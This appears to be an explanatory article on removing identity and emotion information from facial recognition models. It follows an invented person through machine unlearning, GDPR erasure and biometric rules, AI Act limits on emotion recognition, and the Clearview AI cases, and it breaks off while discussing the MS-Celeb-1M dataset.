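# Removing Identity and Emotion Information from Facial Recognition Models, and the Right to Be Forgotten

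## How face models hold a person's data and what a deletion request can ask for

Facial recognition software identifies a person from an image of their face. It uses a model, in practice a neural network, which computes its output using millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers train the network by running a large collection of photographs through it while an automatic procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs are correct. Surveillance, authentication and security systems now depend on such models, and similar models estimate a person's expression instead of their identity.

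People in the European Union can ask an organisation to erase the data it holds about them, under the right to erasure, also called the right to be forgotten. A request to erase a postal address is clear, because there is a record to delete. A facial recognition system may have stored a person's photographs and, separately, a string of numbers representing the face, and the photographs may also have had an effect spread across the model's weights. The person, the company and the regulator can reasonably disagree about which of these the request covers.

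### Three kinds of model

The simplest face model is a closed-set classifier, which picks a name from a fixed list. Suppose a developer trains one for an office door on photographs of 200 employees. *Machine Unlearning in Low-Dimensional Feature Subspace* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes a common construction in which a backbone reduces the image to a shorter list of numbers and a final layer turns that list into one score per class. Each employee is a class, so the door software computes 200 scores and picks the highest. A stranger's face also produces 200 scores, none of which means "somebody else". Adding a new employee requires a new class and more training.

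In such a model, the part that concerns one person is fairly easy to identify. Shrishak (2025) interprets a deletion request against such a system to mean that classification should stop working for that person's class. This interpretation appears in *Effective implementation of data subjects' rights*, a report for an expert programme of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators.

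Most large systems have to handle people who are not on any list, so they need open-set recognition. An open-set model turns any face into an embedding rather than a name. An embedding is a list of numbers, and embeddings of the same person's images lie close together. In *Damnatio Memoriae*, Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026) trained such a model on photographs of 100,000 people, with 512 numbers in each embedding.

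Training resembles closed-set classification. *Face Identity Unlearning for Retrieval via Embedding Dispersion* (Zakharov, 2025) describes a standard method, CosFace, in which the network has a temporary final layer containing one direction in the embedding space for each person in the training set. Training measures the angle between each photograph's embedding and every direction, and the penalty becomes small only when the right person's direction fits better than every other by a fixed margin. Öztürk and colleagues set that margin at 0.4, on a scale where a perfect fit scores 1. Over millions of photographs, this pulls each person's images into a tight cluster and pushes the clusters apart. Photographs of people who weren't in the training set also cluster by person, so the final layer can be removed after training.

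To compare two faces, the software scales both embeddings to length one, multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the products. The result is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The system declares two faces to be the same person if their score is above a match threshold set by the operator. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the threshold is 0.30, two photographs of one woman taken years apart score 0.62, and one of them scores 0.05 against a photograph of a stranger. The system would match the woman's two photographs with each other but would not match her with the stranger. The score of 0.62 is realistic, since Öztürk and colleagues show example pairs of one person on separate occasions with scores between 0.62 and 0.74.

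Operators set the threshold by comparing many pairs of different people and picking a score that only a tolerable share of those pairs exceeds. That share is the false-match rate. The true-match rate is the share of same-person pairs that the system accepts. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. For one group of 1,000 people, the unaltered model of Öztürk and colleagues accepted about 91 per cent of same-person pairs when the threshold allowed one false match in 10,000, and nearly 99 per cent when it allowed one in 100. Whether a system "recognises" somebody therefore depends partly on the threshold, which the operator can change without changing the model.

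To recognise a person later, an operator stores a template, which is an embedding or an average of several, in a database called the gallery. In verification, the system compares a new face with the template of one claimed identity, as at a passport gate. In identification, it searches the whole gallery and reports the best-scoring template if its score clears the threshold. The operator can enrol a new person with one or two photographs, without retraining the model.

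The remaining model, an expression classifier, is built like the office-door system, but its classes are expressions instead of individual people. There are usually about seven: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise and neutral. The model scores a photograph for each class, and the software reports the class with the highest score. If a developer removes the class "fear", the model stops reporting fear for everybody. If the developer instead removes the effect of one person's photographs, the model keeps all its classes and still assigns one of them to that person's face. Fang and colleagues accordingly treat forgetting an identity and forgetting an emotion category as separate applications.

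### Where one person's data sits

Marta Lind, an invented person, put forty photographs of herself on a public photo-sharing site over several years. A software developer collected them, along with photographs of 100,000 other people, and used them all to train an open-set recognition model. The developer also labelled Marta's photographs by expression and used them to train an expression classifier. A sports arena where Marta has a season ticket bought both models. When she signed up for entry by face, the arena took five photographs of her, averaged their embeddings into a template and stored it in its gallery. The cameras at the gate recognise her and record whether she looks happy.

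Marta's data is therefore held in three kinds of place. The first is the training images, which the developer keeps on its servers as ordinary files. The developer can find her forty photographs if it recorded where each file came from. According to Shrishak, a developer needs such records to honour an erasure request, but they are not enough because they don't show how the photographs affected the model.

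That effect is in the model weights, which have no entry under Marta's name. Shrishak likens a trained model to a lossy compression of its training data and explains why nobody can simply pick one person out of it. Each small training update depends on all the updates before it, so a photograph used on the first day has some effect on every later update. For deep networks, developers can only estimate how a given image changed the weights, and those estimates take a lot of computation. The image may also have had very little lasting effect. Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Models in the dark*, stress that a model is not equivalent to its training data, since it may fail to retain individual items. The one component that corresponds to Marta alone is her direction in the temporary final layer, if the developer still has it. But the arena doesn't use that layer, and deleting her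 direction would not change the rest of the weights, which her photographs helped to shape.

The gallery, the last of the three, belongs to the arena. Marta's template in it was made from her five sign-up photographs, not the forty on the photo-sharing site. A person can be in a gallery without having been in a training set, and the reverse is just as common. If the arena erased Marta's template, the developer would still have her photographs.

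Copies of the model complicate deletion, because the weights that Marta's photographs influenced exist at the developer, the arena and every other customer, and some customers may have trained the model further on their own pictures. Grasshoff and colleagues call such derived models "models in the dark" and note that companies in the chain rarely know who is involved more than one step away from them. Marta is in an even worse position, because she knows about the arena, where she signed up, but may never have heard of the developer.

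### What machine unlearning means

Erasing a file or a template is routine database work. Computer scientists have developed machine unlearning to remove the influence of chosen training data from a trained model's weights. Zakharov credits the term to Cao and Yang. The forget set is the data to remove, and the retain set is everything the model must still handle properly. If Marta asks the developer to remove her from the recognition model, the forget set is her forty photographs and the retain set is everybody else's.

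Exact unlearning means retraining so that the deleted data has no influence on the resulting model. In the simplest case, the developer discards the old model and trains a new one from scratch without the forty photographs. This is expensive for a large model, and most research has gone into approximate unlearning, in which the developer adjusts the existing model until it resembles the one retraining would have produced.

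"Resembles" needs a definition, and randomness makes the definition awkward. Training software shuffles the photographs and handles them in batches, so two runs on identical data can end with different weights. There is no single correct retrained model to aim for. Researchers therefore compare probabilities. Take any property B that a finished model might have, for instance that it gives a certain pair of photographs a score above 0.30. Write μ(B) for the probability that retraining yields a model with that property, and ν(B) for the probability that the unlearning procedure does. An unlearning procedure meets the tolerances ε and δ if, for every B,

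μ(B) ≤ e^ε · ν(B) + δ  and  ν(B) ≤ e^ε · μ(B) + δ.

Unlearning is exact when both tolerances, ε and δ, are zero, which means the two procedures produce every kind of model equally often. Otherwise it is approximate. With ε at 0.1 and δ at zero, for example, any property of the model is at most about 10.5 per cent more likely under one procedure than under the other. In practice, "approximate" also covers many methods that have no proven tolerance, whose developers rely instead on tests of the finished model.

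Öztürk and colleagues point out that researchers use "unlearning" for two different aims. The classical aim is the one just defined, a model like the one that retraining would give. The other, which they call adversarial forgetting, is a model that no longer matches each chosen person's photographs to one another but works as before for everybody else. The meaning of "forget set" also depends on the aim. In Zakharov's formulation it consists of training images, whereas in the experiments of Öztürk and colleagues it consists of people whom the developers had kept out of the training data, so there was no influence of their photographs to remove.

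### The right to erasure

The legal rule is in Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), which is headed "Right to erasure ('right to be forgotten')". The phrase "right to be forgotten" also appears in recital 65, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, which KEI's *The right to be forgotten in the GDPR* reproduces. It became widely familiar in 2014, when the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the Google Spain case that people may ask a search engine to remove certain links about them. Grasshoff and colleagues cite a critic of the term "right to be forgotten" who objects to "outdated metaphors like remembering and forgetting", which suit human minds better than machine learning.

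Article 17 requires the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, to erase that data "without undue delay" if any of six grounds applies.

| Ground for erasure | How it might arise for Marta |
|---|---|
| The controller no longer needs the data for the original purpose | She gives up her season ticket |
| The person withdraws consent, and no other legal ground exists | She agreed to entry by face and changes her mind |
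| The person objects, and the controller has no overriding legitimate grounds (or the purpose is direct marketing) | She objects to the developer's use of her photographs |
| The processing was unlawful | The developer had no right to collect the photographs |
| Another law requires erasure | National law sets a limit on how long the arena may keep gate data |
| The controller collected the data while offering an online service to a child | She opened her photo-sharing account as a child |

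Consent matters particularly here, because the GDPR protects biometric data used to identify someone more strictly than most other data.

There are five exceptions, each limited to processing that is necessary for its purpose. They cover (1) freedom of expression and information; (2) legal obligations, tasks in the public interest and official authority; (3) public health; (4) archiving, research and statistics, where erasure would make the work impossible or seriously impair it; and (5) legal claims. A police force could invoke official authority, and a university laboratory could invoke research. A sports arena would struggle to invoke any of them, at least for face recognition at its ticket gate.

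A controller that has made the data public must also take reasonable steps, given the available technology and the cost, to tell other controllers that the person wants links and copies erased. This could matter more to Marta than the erasure itself if the photo-sharing site published her pictures and knows who collected them.

Article 12 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* gives the controller one month from receiving a request to tell the person what it has done. The controller may take two more months if the requests are complex or numerous, but it must tell the person about the extension and the reasons for it within the first month. If it refuses, it must explain why within the same month and tell the person that they can complain to a regulator or go to court. It must handle requests for free unless it can show that a request is manifestly unfounded or excessive. If it has reasonable doubts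 about who is asking, it may request more information to confirm their identity, which for a face database could well be another photograph of the face.

Article 17 does not mention models, weights or training. It requires the erasure of "personal data", so it applies to the developer's weights only if they count as personal data. The EU is revising the GDPR through a package called the Digital Omnibus. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). A day later, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states want to keep the existing definition of personal data and that the European Parliament had yet to settle its own position.

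### What Marta might be asking for

Marta's letter may contain nothing more specific than "please delete my face". The people who receive it could take it to demand any of the following:

- Delete the records, so that the developer erases the forty photographs and the arena erases the five sign-up photographs and the template.
- Delete the whole model, because the developer used her photographs to make it.
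- Undo the training, so that the model becomes what it would have been without her photographs.
- Stop recognising her, so that the model no longer matches one picture of her to another, whatever data the developer trained it on.
- Stop inferring emotion, so that the cameras at the gate no longer label her expression or anybody else's.

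## Why facial identity and expression count as private data

### The legal status of a face image

Under the GDPR, personal data is any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A photograph of a face qualifies even if it is never searched, because someone who knows the person can recognise them. Facial data can also fall into the GDPR's "special categories", alongside health, religion and sexual orientation. Organisations may not process data in these categories unless an exception applies. According to *Legal Nature of Biometric Data*, the reform that produced the GDPR was the first European legislation to define biometric data, and it also treated that data as sensitive.

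Two provisions of the GDPR decide whether facial data is special category data. Article 4(14) defines biometric data as personal data that results from specific technical processing, relates to a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, and allows or confirms their unique identification. Article 9(1) restricts the processing of biometric data "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a natural person". The United Kingdom has kept the same wording. *Key data protection concepts*, by the UK data protection regulator (the ICO), explains that whether data is biometric depends on the qualities of the data itself, and that biometric data becomes special category data when an organisation uses it for unique identification. The ICO's *What is special category data?* gives the example of a gym whose members scan a fingerprint at the turnstile, and the same rule applies to face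 scans used to identify people at an entrance.

Under Recital 51, reproduced in VeraSafe's *Recital 51 Protecting sensitive personal data*, photographs count as biometric data only when an organisation processes them through "a specific technical means" that allows unique identification or authentication. Without this limit, every school yearbook and newspaper archive would need an exception under Article 9.

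Ireland's Public Services Card illustrates the difference between storing a photograph and processing it biometrically. According to an answer in the Irish parliament that cited the recital (Oireachtas, 2018), collecting a simple JPEG image and printing it on the card did not involve special category data. But the department behind the card also ran face-matching software on applicants' photographs. In June 2025, Ireland's Data Protection Commission found that the department had no valid legal basis for that biometric processing and fined it €550,000.

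The arena would probably rely on the exception for explicit consent. The developer never asked Marta for consent, so it might try the exception for data that a person has "manifestly made public". The EDPB rejected this reasoning in its guidelines on police use of facial recognition, because publishing a photograph does not publish the biometric data that software can extract from it. Similarly, under the *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices*, people do not consent to being included in a face recognition database merely by posting pictures of themselves on social media.

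The embeddings that the developer computes during training are harder to classify. An embedding of Marta's face could identify her, but the developer uses it to adjust the weights and then discards it. The developer could argue that its purpose is to build a product, not to identify her. Marta could reply that training consists of matching each photograph to the right person. If she is right, the developer needed an Article 9 exception for all 100,000 people.

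The pending revision of the GDPR could loosen Article 9. Lexgo's *The Digital Omnibus GDPR update* describes a proposed exemption for biometric verification, which the EU's data protection bodies welcomed. It would apply when people control both their biometric data and the means of checking it, as with a template stored on their own phone. The arena keeps Marta's template on its own servers, so the exemption would not apply. The change is also not imminent, because divisions within the European Parliament's largest group led to a pause in its negotiations, according to *Digital Omnibus* by Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish business confederation.

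### Why the law treats faces so strictly

A person can change a stolen password but not a face. The Illinois legislature made this argument in 2008 when it passed the Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), contrasting biometrics with social security numbers, which the authorities can replace. The argument applies more to the face than to the template, the embedding stored for each person. Embeddings from different models are generally not comparable, so after a leak the arena could switch models and enrol everyone again. But anyone with a photograph of Marta could still compute a new embedding.

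Faces are also easy to collect. A fingerprint reader requires Marta to touch it, whereas a camera can capture her face from across a street without her noticing. She still has privacy to lose even though she shows her face to everybody she passes, because a passer-by can't compare it with millions of photographs. The European Commission considers the untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or CCTV incompatible with a right "to remain anonymous". The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that create or expand facial recognition databases in this way. The Commission excludes image collections used only to train or test models, where nobody identifies the people in them, so the ban might not cover Marta's developer.

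A face also links records that a person has kept separate. In *Face Recognition and Privacy in the Age of Augmented Reality*, Acquisti, Gross and Stutzman (2014) compared photographs from a dating site, whose members used pseudonyms, with public Facebook profile pictures and identified about one member in ten. They then photographed students on a university campus and identified roughly a third of them by the same method. Both experiments used off-the-shelf software that predates current neural networks, so the rates would probably be higher now.

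### The Illinois approach

BIPA also treats a photograph differently from a measurement taken from it. The law covers a "scan of hand or face geometry" but expressly excludes photographs. In *Rivera v. Google* (2017), a federal judge rejected Google's argument that this exclusion extended to face templates computed from photographs. The data must still be able to identify someone. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that the law did not cover the numbers Facebook had computed from the faces of non-users, because they could not identify those people.

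The two laws differ more in what they require. Under BIPA, a company must explain in writing what it is collecting and obtain a written release before it starts. It must destroy the data once it has achieved the original purpose or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first, so Marta would not have to request deletion. She could also sue without waiting for a regulator, for $1,000 per negligent violation or $5,000 per reckless or intentional one. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), a case about a boy's thumbprint taken for a theme park season pass, the Illinois Supreme Court decided that a plaintiff need not show harm beyond the violation itself. A 2024 amendment limits a person to one recovery for repeated scans by the same company using the same method.

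Bystanders may struggle to prove that a system scanned them. Kimery (2026) reports in *Amazon and Ring seek dismissal of Familiar Faces biometric privacy lawsuit* that Amazon and its doorbell-camera company Ring used this difficulty in their defence against a lawsuit over the Familiar Faces feature. They argued that the plaintiffs had not shown that the feature had processed their faces, and that broader state laws could not support biometric claims that lawmakers had not authorised.

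### When an inferred emotion is sensitive data

If the arena's software records "happy, 3 March, 19:04" beside Marta's ticket number, the record is personal data because it relates to an identified person, even if the software misread her mood. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Nowak* (2017), a case about an examiner's comments on an exam script, that personal data includes opinions and assessments. Marta can therefore ask for a copy of the record or, if one of the legal grounds applies, for its erasure. She can also ask the arena to correct it, though it would be hard to prove how she felt at the time.

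Article 9 does not list emotions as a special category of data. The biometric category doesn't usually cover them either, because an expression classifier would give thousands of smiling people much the same scores. If one camera feeds both of the arena's models, the template used to recognise Marta is special category data, while the label "happy" is ordinary personal data.

The label becomes special category data if it reveals something on the list. Health is the most likely case, since the GDPR counts mental health as health data. If the arena's software marked Marta as probably depressed based on a season of sad expressions, that label would be health data. Her expressions during a political speech could also reveal her opinions. The Court of Justice has interpreted "reveal" broadly. In a 2022 Lithuanian case, it held that publishing the name of an official's partner could indirectly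 disclose sexual orientation. In *Meta v. Bundeskartellamt* (2023), it added that the protection applies even if the information is incorrect or the company was not looking for it, so a mistaken inference of depression is also protected.

The limits of this reasoning are unclear. One "sad" label reveals almost nothing about a person's health, but a long enough record of their moods might support a guess about it.

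| What the organisation holds | Personal data? | Special category data? |
|---|---|---|
| Marta's photograph in an ordinary folder | Yes | Not merely because it shows her face |
| An embedding computed only for training | Yes, if the developer can link it to her | Disputed |
| Her template in the arena's gallery | Yes | Yes |
| "Happy" beside her ticket number | Yes | Normally no |
| "Probably depressed" beside her ticket number | Yes | Yes, even if wrong |
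| A nightly total of happy faces | No, if nobody can trace it to individuals | No |

Even the software in the last row briefly processes personal data, because it has to analyse each visitor's image to produce the total. Breaking the ordinary rules can also lead to fines. In 2022 Hungary's data protection authority fined Budapest Bank about €650,000 over software that analysed customers' emotions in recorded telephone calls.

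### The AI Act's rules on emotion recognition

The AI Act regulates AI systems rather than individual records. Article 3(39) defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system for identifying or inferring people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. The European Commission says "biometric data" is broader in the AI Act than in the GDPR, because the AI Act does not require the data to allow unique identification. Facial expressions and the way a person types therefore both qualify. A system that infers emotion only from the content of written text is outside the definition.

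Pain and fatigue do not count as emotions, so software that detects a drowsy driver does not count as emotion recognition either. Nor does software that only detects an obvious expression. In the Commission's examples, a broadcaster that counts how often its newsreaders smile is not using emotion recognition, but software that concludes a person is happy does count. The arena's classifier would be covered because it has classes for anger and happiness. A similar product with the classes "smile" and "frown" might not be, unless the customer used its results to infer feelings.

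Article 5(1)(f) prohibits the sale and use of such systems in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Consent is not an exception. The Commission interprets both places widely and includes job applicants and prospective students. Its examples include the following:

- A call centre may not track its employees' anger from their voices, but this provision does not stop it from tracking its customers' anger.
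- A university may track students' eyes during an online exam to detect cheating, but may not use the same system to detect anxiety.
- A person may use a language-learning app with emotion recognition at home, but a school may not require its students to use it.
- A drama school may use emotion recognition in role-play if the results cannot affect the students' grades.

The Commission reads the exceptions narrowly. The medical exception covers therapeutic uses of certified medical devices, and does not allow an employer to look for burnout or depression among its staff. The safety exception covers protecting life and health, but not preventing theft. An employer could measure stress in people who operate dangerous machines if that stress created a specific danger, but could not reuse the data to assess their performance.

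Marta enters the arena as a customer, so the ban does not protect her, but the stewards at the same gate are at work. The Commission discusses a very similar case, in which a system monitors the crowd at a football stadium for aggressive behaviour while security staff are present. It places the system outside the ban because employees are not its main target, but expects the operator to take precautions against screening them and to ensure they are not adversely affected. These interpretations are not binding, and the Court of Justice has the final say, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025).

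An amending law, separate from the unfinished revision of the GDPR, changed the rules in 2026. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), slow work on technical standards and national oversight bodies made compliance harder than expected. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) does not change the ban on emotion recognition at work and in education, which has applied since 2 February 2025. Organisations that use emotion recognition elsewhere have had to notify the people exposed to it since 2 August 2026. Legislators did not postpone that date, according to Mondaq.

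They did postpone the duties for "high-risk" systems, which include risk management and human oversight and cover emotion recognition outside workplaces and schools. These duties now start on 2 December 2027, and a system already on the market or in use by then is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. Public authorities must bring even older systems into compliance by 2 August 2030. So in December 2026, the arena's main obligation to Marta under the AI Act is to tell her that the system exists. Any right to stop it from labelling her has to come from the GDPR.

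### Do faces reveal emotions?

Recital 44 of the AI Act contains two different arguments for protecting people from emotion recognition. One is that the technology is intrusive because it exposes inner states. People choose whom to tell that they are frightened or bored, and an employee may have good reason to hide their opinion of a manager's plan. Facial movements are partly involuntary, so a camera that could detect feelings from them would take that choice away. By this argument, more accurate software does more harm.

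The other argument is that facial movements are poor evidence of feelings, so the software attributes states to people that they may not be in. Its classic statement is *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a 2019 review by Lisa Feldman Barrett, Ralph Adolphs, Stacy Marsella, Aleix Martinez and Seth Pollak. The five scientists, who began with differing views, examined more than 1,000 studies of the six emotions that expression classifiers usually report. They found that people do smile when happy or scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but that the connection fails in three respects:

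- **Reliability:** people who feel an emotion often do not make the expected face. In Barrett's summary of the evidence, angry people scowl less than 30 per cent of the time.
- **Specificity:** the same face occurs with other emotions, or with none. People also scowl when they concentrate.
- **Generalisability:** the patterns vary between cultures and situations, and researchers have studied too few populations to establish universal rules.

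A calculation shows how the first two problems combine. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people at the gate are angry and 30 of them scowl, while 5 per cent of the other 900, or 45 people, scowl because of the sun or a bad phone connection. Software that treats every scowl as anger would label 75 people angry. It would be wrong about 45 of them and would miss 70 of the 100 angry people. Only the 30 per cent figure comes from the research; the other numbers are invented.

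Barrett and colleagues also criticised the evidence for universal recognition. In many experiments, participants matched a posed face to a word from a short list of emotions. Agreement falls considerably when they have to supply their own words. The review influenced the law at least indirectly. Recital 44 names three shortcomings: limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability. The European Commission also cites an article about the review when it notes doubts about accuracy.

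Other psychologists think this is too pessimistic. In *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, Cowen, Keltner and colleagues (2021) used a neural network to analyse six million videos from 144 countries. They found that particular expressions tended to accompany particular kinds of event, such as weddings or fireworks, and that 12 world regions shared about 70 per cent of these associations. Barrett objected in a commentary that the network had learned its categories from the judgements of English speakers in India, so it might have applied one group's interpretations to everyone.

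The study is good evidence that facial behaviour is not arbitrary. It is much weaker support for the arena's plan, since knowing that people smile at weddings doesn't tell us what a particular guest feels. More powerful AI will not solve this by itself. If a model is trained on onlookers' labels, improving it will make its predictions match those labels more closely, but the onlookers may be wrong about the person in the photograph.

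Errors can also affect some groups more than others. In *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions*, Rhue (2018) ran photographs of professional basketball players through two commercial systems. Both assigned more negative emotions to Black players than to white players, and one did so even when the players smiled to a similar degree. Microsoft, which made one of the systems, announced in 2022 that it would withdraw emotion inference from its general face analysis service, citing among other reasons the lack of scientific agreement on what emotions are.

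The two arguments conflict only if each is a claim about every inference. A system could easily expose Marta's true feelings one day and misread them the next, and she could not tell the arena which reading was correct without disclosing how she felt. A weak signal may also become more informative when software combines it with other evidence, such as months of recordings of the same person.

Concerns about error and concerns about exposure lead to different remedies. If error is the whole problem, a developer can collect more varied faces and improve the model, and the case for a ban weakens as accuracy rises. If exposure is the problem, those improvements make it worse. Either argument supports a ban in workplaces and schools, because employees and students can rarely refuse the system or challenge its results.

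### What people think of emotion inference

Surveys suggest that most people dislike emotion detection, particularly when it identifies them. McStay reported a 2015 survey of 2,068 people in the UK. About half rejected emotion detection in any form, and just under a third accepted it if the data did not identify them. Only 8 per cent accepted it if the data was linked to their identity, as it is in the arena.

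Opposition to workplace use is stronger. The Pew Research Center surveyed 11,004 American adults in December 2022, and 70 per cent opposed employers' use of AI to analyse workers' facial expressions. The question did not mention emotions or accuracy, so it is unclear which of the two arguments people had in mind.

In *Data Subjects' Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace*, Corvite, Roemmich, Rosenberg and Andalibi (2023) asked 395 Americans to describe in their own words the benefits and risks they expected from the technology. Of these respondents, 51 per cent worried about privacy, 36 per cent mentioned incorrect inferences that employers would accept at face value, and 33 per cent feared unjust employment decisions. Thirty-two per cent expected no benefit to themselves. The sample was only partly representative of the US population, and the questions covered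 emotion AI in general, including systems that analyse voices or text.

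## Deleting records or deleting the whole model

The arena and the developer could meet Marta's request without machine unlearning. They could erase her photographs and template, or the developer could erase the entire model. Erasing only her records stops the arena from naming her, which may be all she wants, but it leaves the developer with a model trained on photographs that it may have had no right to use.

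### The case for deleting only the records

The arena's software can identify Marta only because the gallery holds her template next to her ticket number. Once the arena erases that template, the same camera and model can't identify her, just as they can't identify a visitor who never signed up. If the arena also erases the five sign-up photographs, it has nothing to compute a new template from.

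Deleting the model would give Marta limited protection, because the developer could train another open-set model without her forty photographs, and the arena could use that model to recognise her after enrolling her once. Erasing her template takes seconds and does not affect other people, and an inspector can check the result by searching the gallery for her face. The developer would still have to erase the forty photographs so that they could not go into its next model.

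The argument doesn't work for the office-door classifier, which has a class for each employee. It also works only if someone deliberately enrols each person in the gallery. That is true of the arena, but some companies fill their galleries automatically.

### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, an American company, runs a search engine for faces. Its crawler collects pictures of people from public websites such as Facebook and YouTube, and its software computes a template from each face. The company stores the pictures and templates indefinitely, according to Iyer's (2026) British Columbia Court of Appeal judgment in *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)*. By 2023 it had 30 billion images. A customer, typically a police force, uploads a photograph and receives matching pictures with links to the pages they came from. Clearview doesn't need to store names, because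 the linked page often includes one.

Deleting records should be a powerful remedy against a company like Clearview, since the records are what it sells. Regulators have mostly ordered this remedy. According to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025), the UK regulator fined Clearview £7.5 million and issued an enforcement notice in May 2022. The notice required Clearview to delete the data of UK residents. France's regulator ordered deletion the same year, and in 2023 it imposed a further €5.2 million penalty because Clearview had sent no proof of compliance.

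The privacy commissioner of British Columbia made a similar order in December 2021. Clearview had to make "best efforts" to stop collecting images and "biometric facial arrays" (templates) of people in the province without their consent, and to delete those it already had. The order does not mention the model that computes the templates.

Clearview answered that it could not comply. Complying is difficult because a photograph of a face doesn't show where the person lives, and the crawler collects pictures regardless of location. A Vancouver resident's picture might be on a Texan friend's page with no mention of Canada. The company's chief executive made the same point about France, saying nobody could tell from a public photograph whether a person was French.

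In Illinois, where people were suing it under BIPA, Clearview agreed to take steps to stop acquiring residents' facial data and to block its customers from searching the data it had. In 2020 it told an Illinois court that it would screen out pictures with metadata placing them in the state and web pages with words such as "Chicago" in their addresses. These filters would catch some pictures but must miss a great many. When the British Columbia commissioner asked about these measures, Clearview said it could not do anything similar for the province and did not explain why.

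The Court of Appeal dismissed Clearview's appeal on 18 February 2026. Clearview had argued that "best efforts" was too vague to enforce. Iyer replied that privacy orders routinely use the phrase, and that the commissioner could reasonably require the company to discuss with him what it could do. The order is therefore enforceable, but the court did not settle how many of the province's faces Clearview must find or examine how it would find them. In April, Clearview asked the Supreme Court of Canada for permission to appeal, and the request was still pending in early June, according to the court's docket for *Clearview AI Inc. v. Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia* (2026).

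Clearview has also lost in two other provinces. Mach (2026), in *Alberta Court of Appeal rules Clearview AI breached privacy law*, reports that the Court of Québec, also in 2026, upheld the Quebec regulator's finding that provincial privacy law applied to the company. The Alberta ruling followed on 4 December. Clearview had argued that it was outside Alberta's jurisdiction because it had left the Canadian market in July 2020. The court disagreed, partly because Clearview had designed its business so that it could not avoid collecting Albertans' faces. Clearview had given its inability to tell people apart by location as a reason it could not delete their data, and that inability helped bring the company under Alberta's law.

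According to *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026), Clearview argues in the UK that a deletion order could end its business. This argument depends on the claim that it cannot comply. Full compliance would mean deleting everything only if Clearview can't separate one country's faces from the rest. If it could pick out UK residents, it would lose part of its database and could keep serving customers elsewhere. In the Canadian case, it speculated that people in British Columbia were probably a "miniscule proportion" of the total. A regulator might reply that a company creates this risk itself if it collects faces in a way that makes lawful deletion impossible.

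The Court of Appeal of England and Wales heard the UK case on 19–21 October 2026, and no judgment appears to have followed by early December. The hearing was about jurisdiction, specifically whether Clearview itself monitors people's behaviour, whether its work "relates to" monitoring by its customers, and whether serving foreign governments takes that work outside UK data protection law (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). Even if the regulator wins, a lower tribunal must still consider Clearview's objections to the substance of the notice (A&O Shearman, *Upper Tribunal finds in favour of ICO in appeal against First-tier Tribunal*). More than four years after the notice, no UK court has decided whether Clearview must delete anyone's facial data.

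A class action in the United States produced a settlement whose payout depended on Clearview's future worth. The people whose faces Clearview had taken would therefore have had a financial interest in the database's success. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected that these people might receive nothing if the company lost value, and that the deal placed no meaningful restrictions on the company, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI faces more legal uncertainty in UK and US*. A federal appeals court has since vacated the settlement, calling its benefits for the nationwide class comparatively "meager", Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift* reports.

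### Why opting out can require a photograph

Suppose Marta asks a face search engine to remove her. The company can't do much with her name, because its database organises pictures by embedding and most have no name attached. To find hers, the company has to compute an embedding from a photograph of her and search for close matches. So she has to give it a clear picture of her face, which may be better than any it already had. Clearview's 2022 settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union offered Illinois residents this kind of opt-out, with an online form for uploading a photograph.

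After the company deletes Marta's matches, its crawler could find the same pictures again, or a new one that a friend has posted. To keep her out, the company has to keep her template on a block list and compare it with newly collected faces or with the results of each search. Without the template, it could not tell which new pictures to exclude.

Websites can often avoid this problem with email addresses by storing a hash, a scrambled code computed from the address. They can then recognise the address if it turns up again without keeping a readable copy. An ordinary hash doesn't work for faces because two photographs of Marta never give exactly the same embedding, and even a tiny difference in the input produces an unrelated code. Cryptographers have designed schemes that tolerate small differences, but they usually make matching less accurate.

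It also matters where the company applies the list, although Marta would see no difference from outside. If the company checks faces as it collects pictures, it can discard hers. If it only filters search results, her pictures stay in the database, and the company can make them searchable again by changing a setting.

Like the arena's gate, a block list needs a match threshold. Suppose the engine holds 30 billion pictures and its threshold allows one false match in ten million comparisons. A search for Marta would bring up about 3,000 pictures of other people. The company could remove those as well, or raise the threshold and miss more of the pictures that show Marta in profile or as a child. Marta would prefer the lower threshold, since she loses nothing if strangers' pictures also disappear, but a company that sells searches to the police has an incentive to raise it.

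### Copies that survive deletion

A company can erase only the copies it controls. In 2016 Microsoft published MS-Celeb-1M, a dataset of about ten million photographs of roughly 100,000 people, which it had gathered from the web to help researchers train face recognition models. Despite its name, the dataset included journalists and activists. Microsoft withdrew it in 2019.

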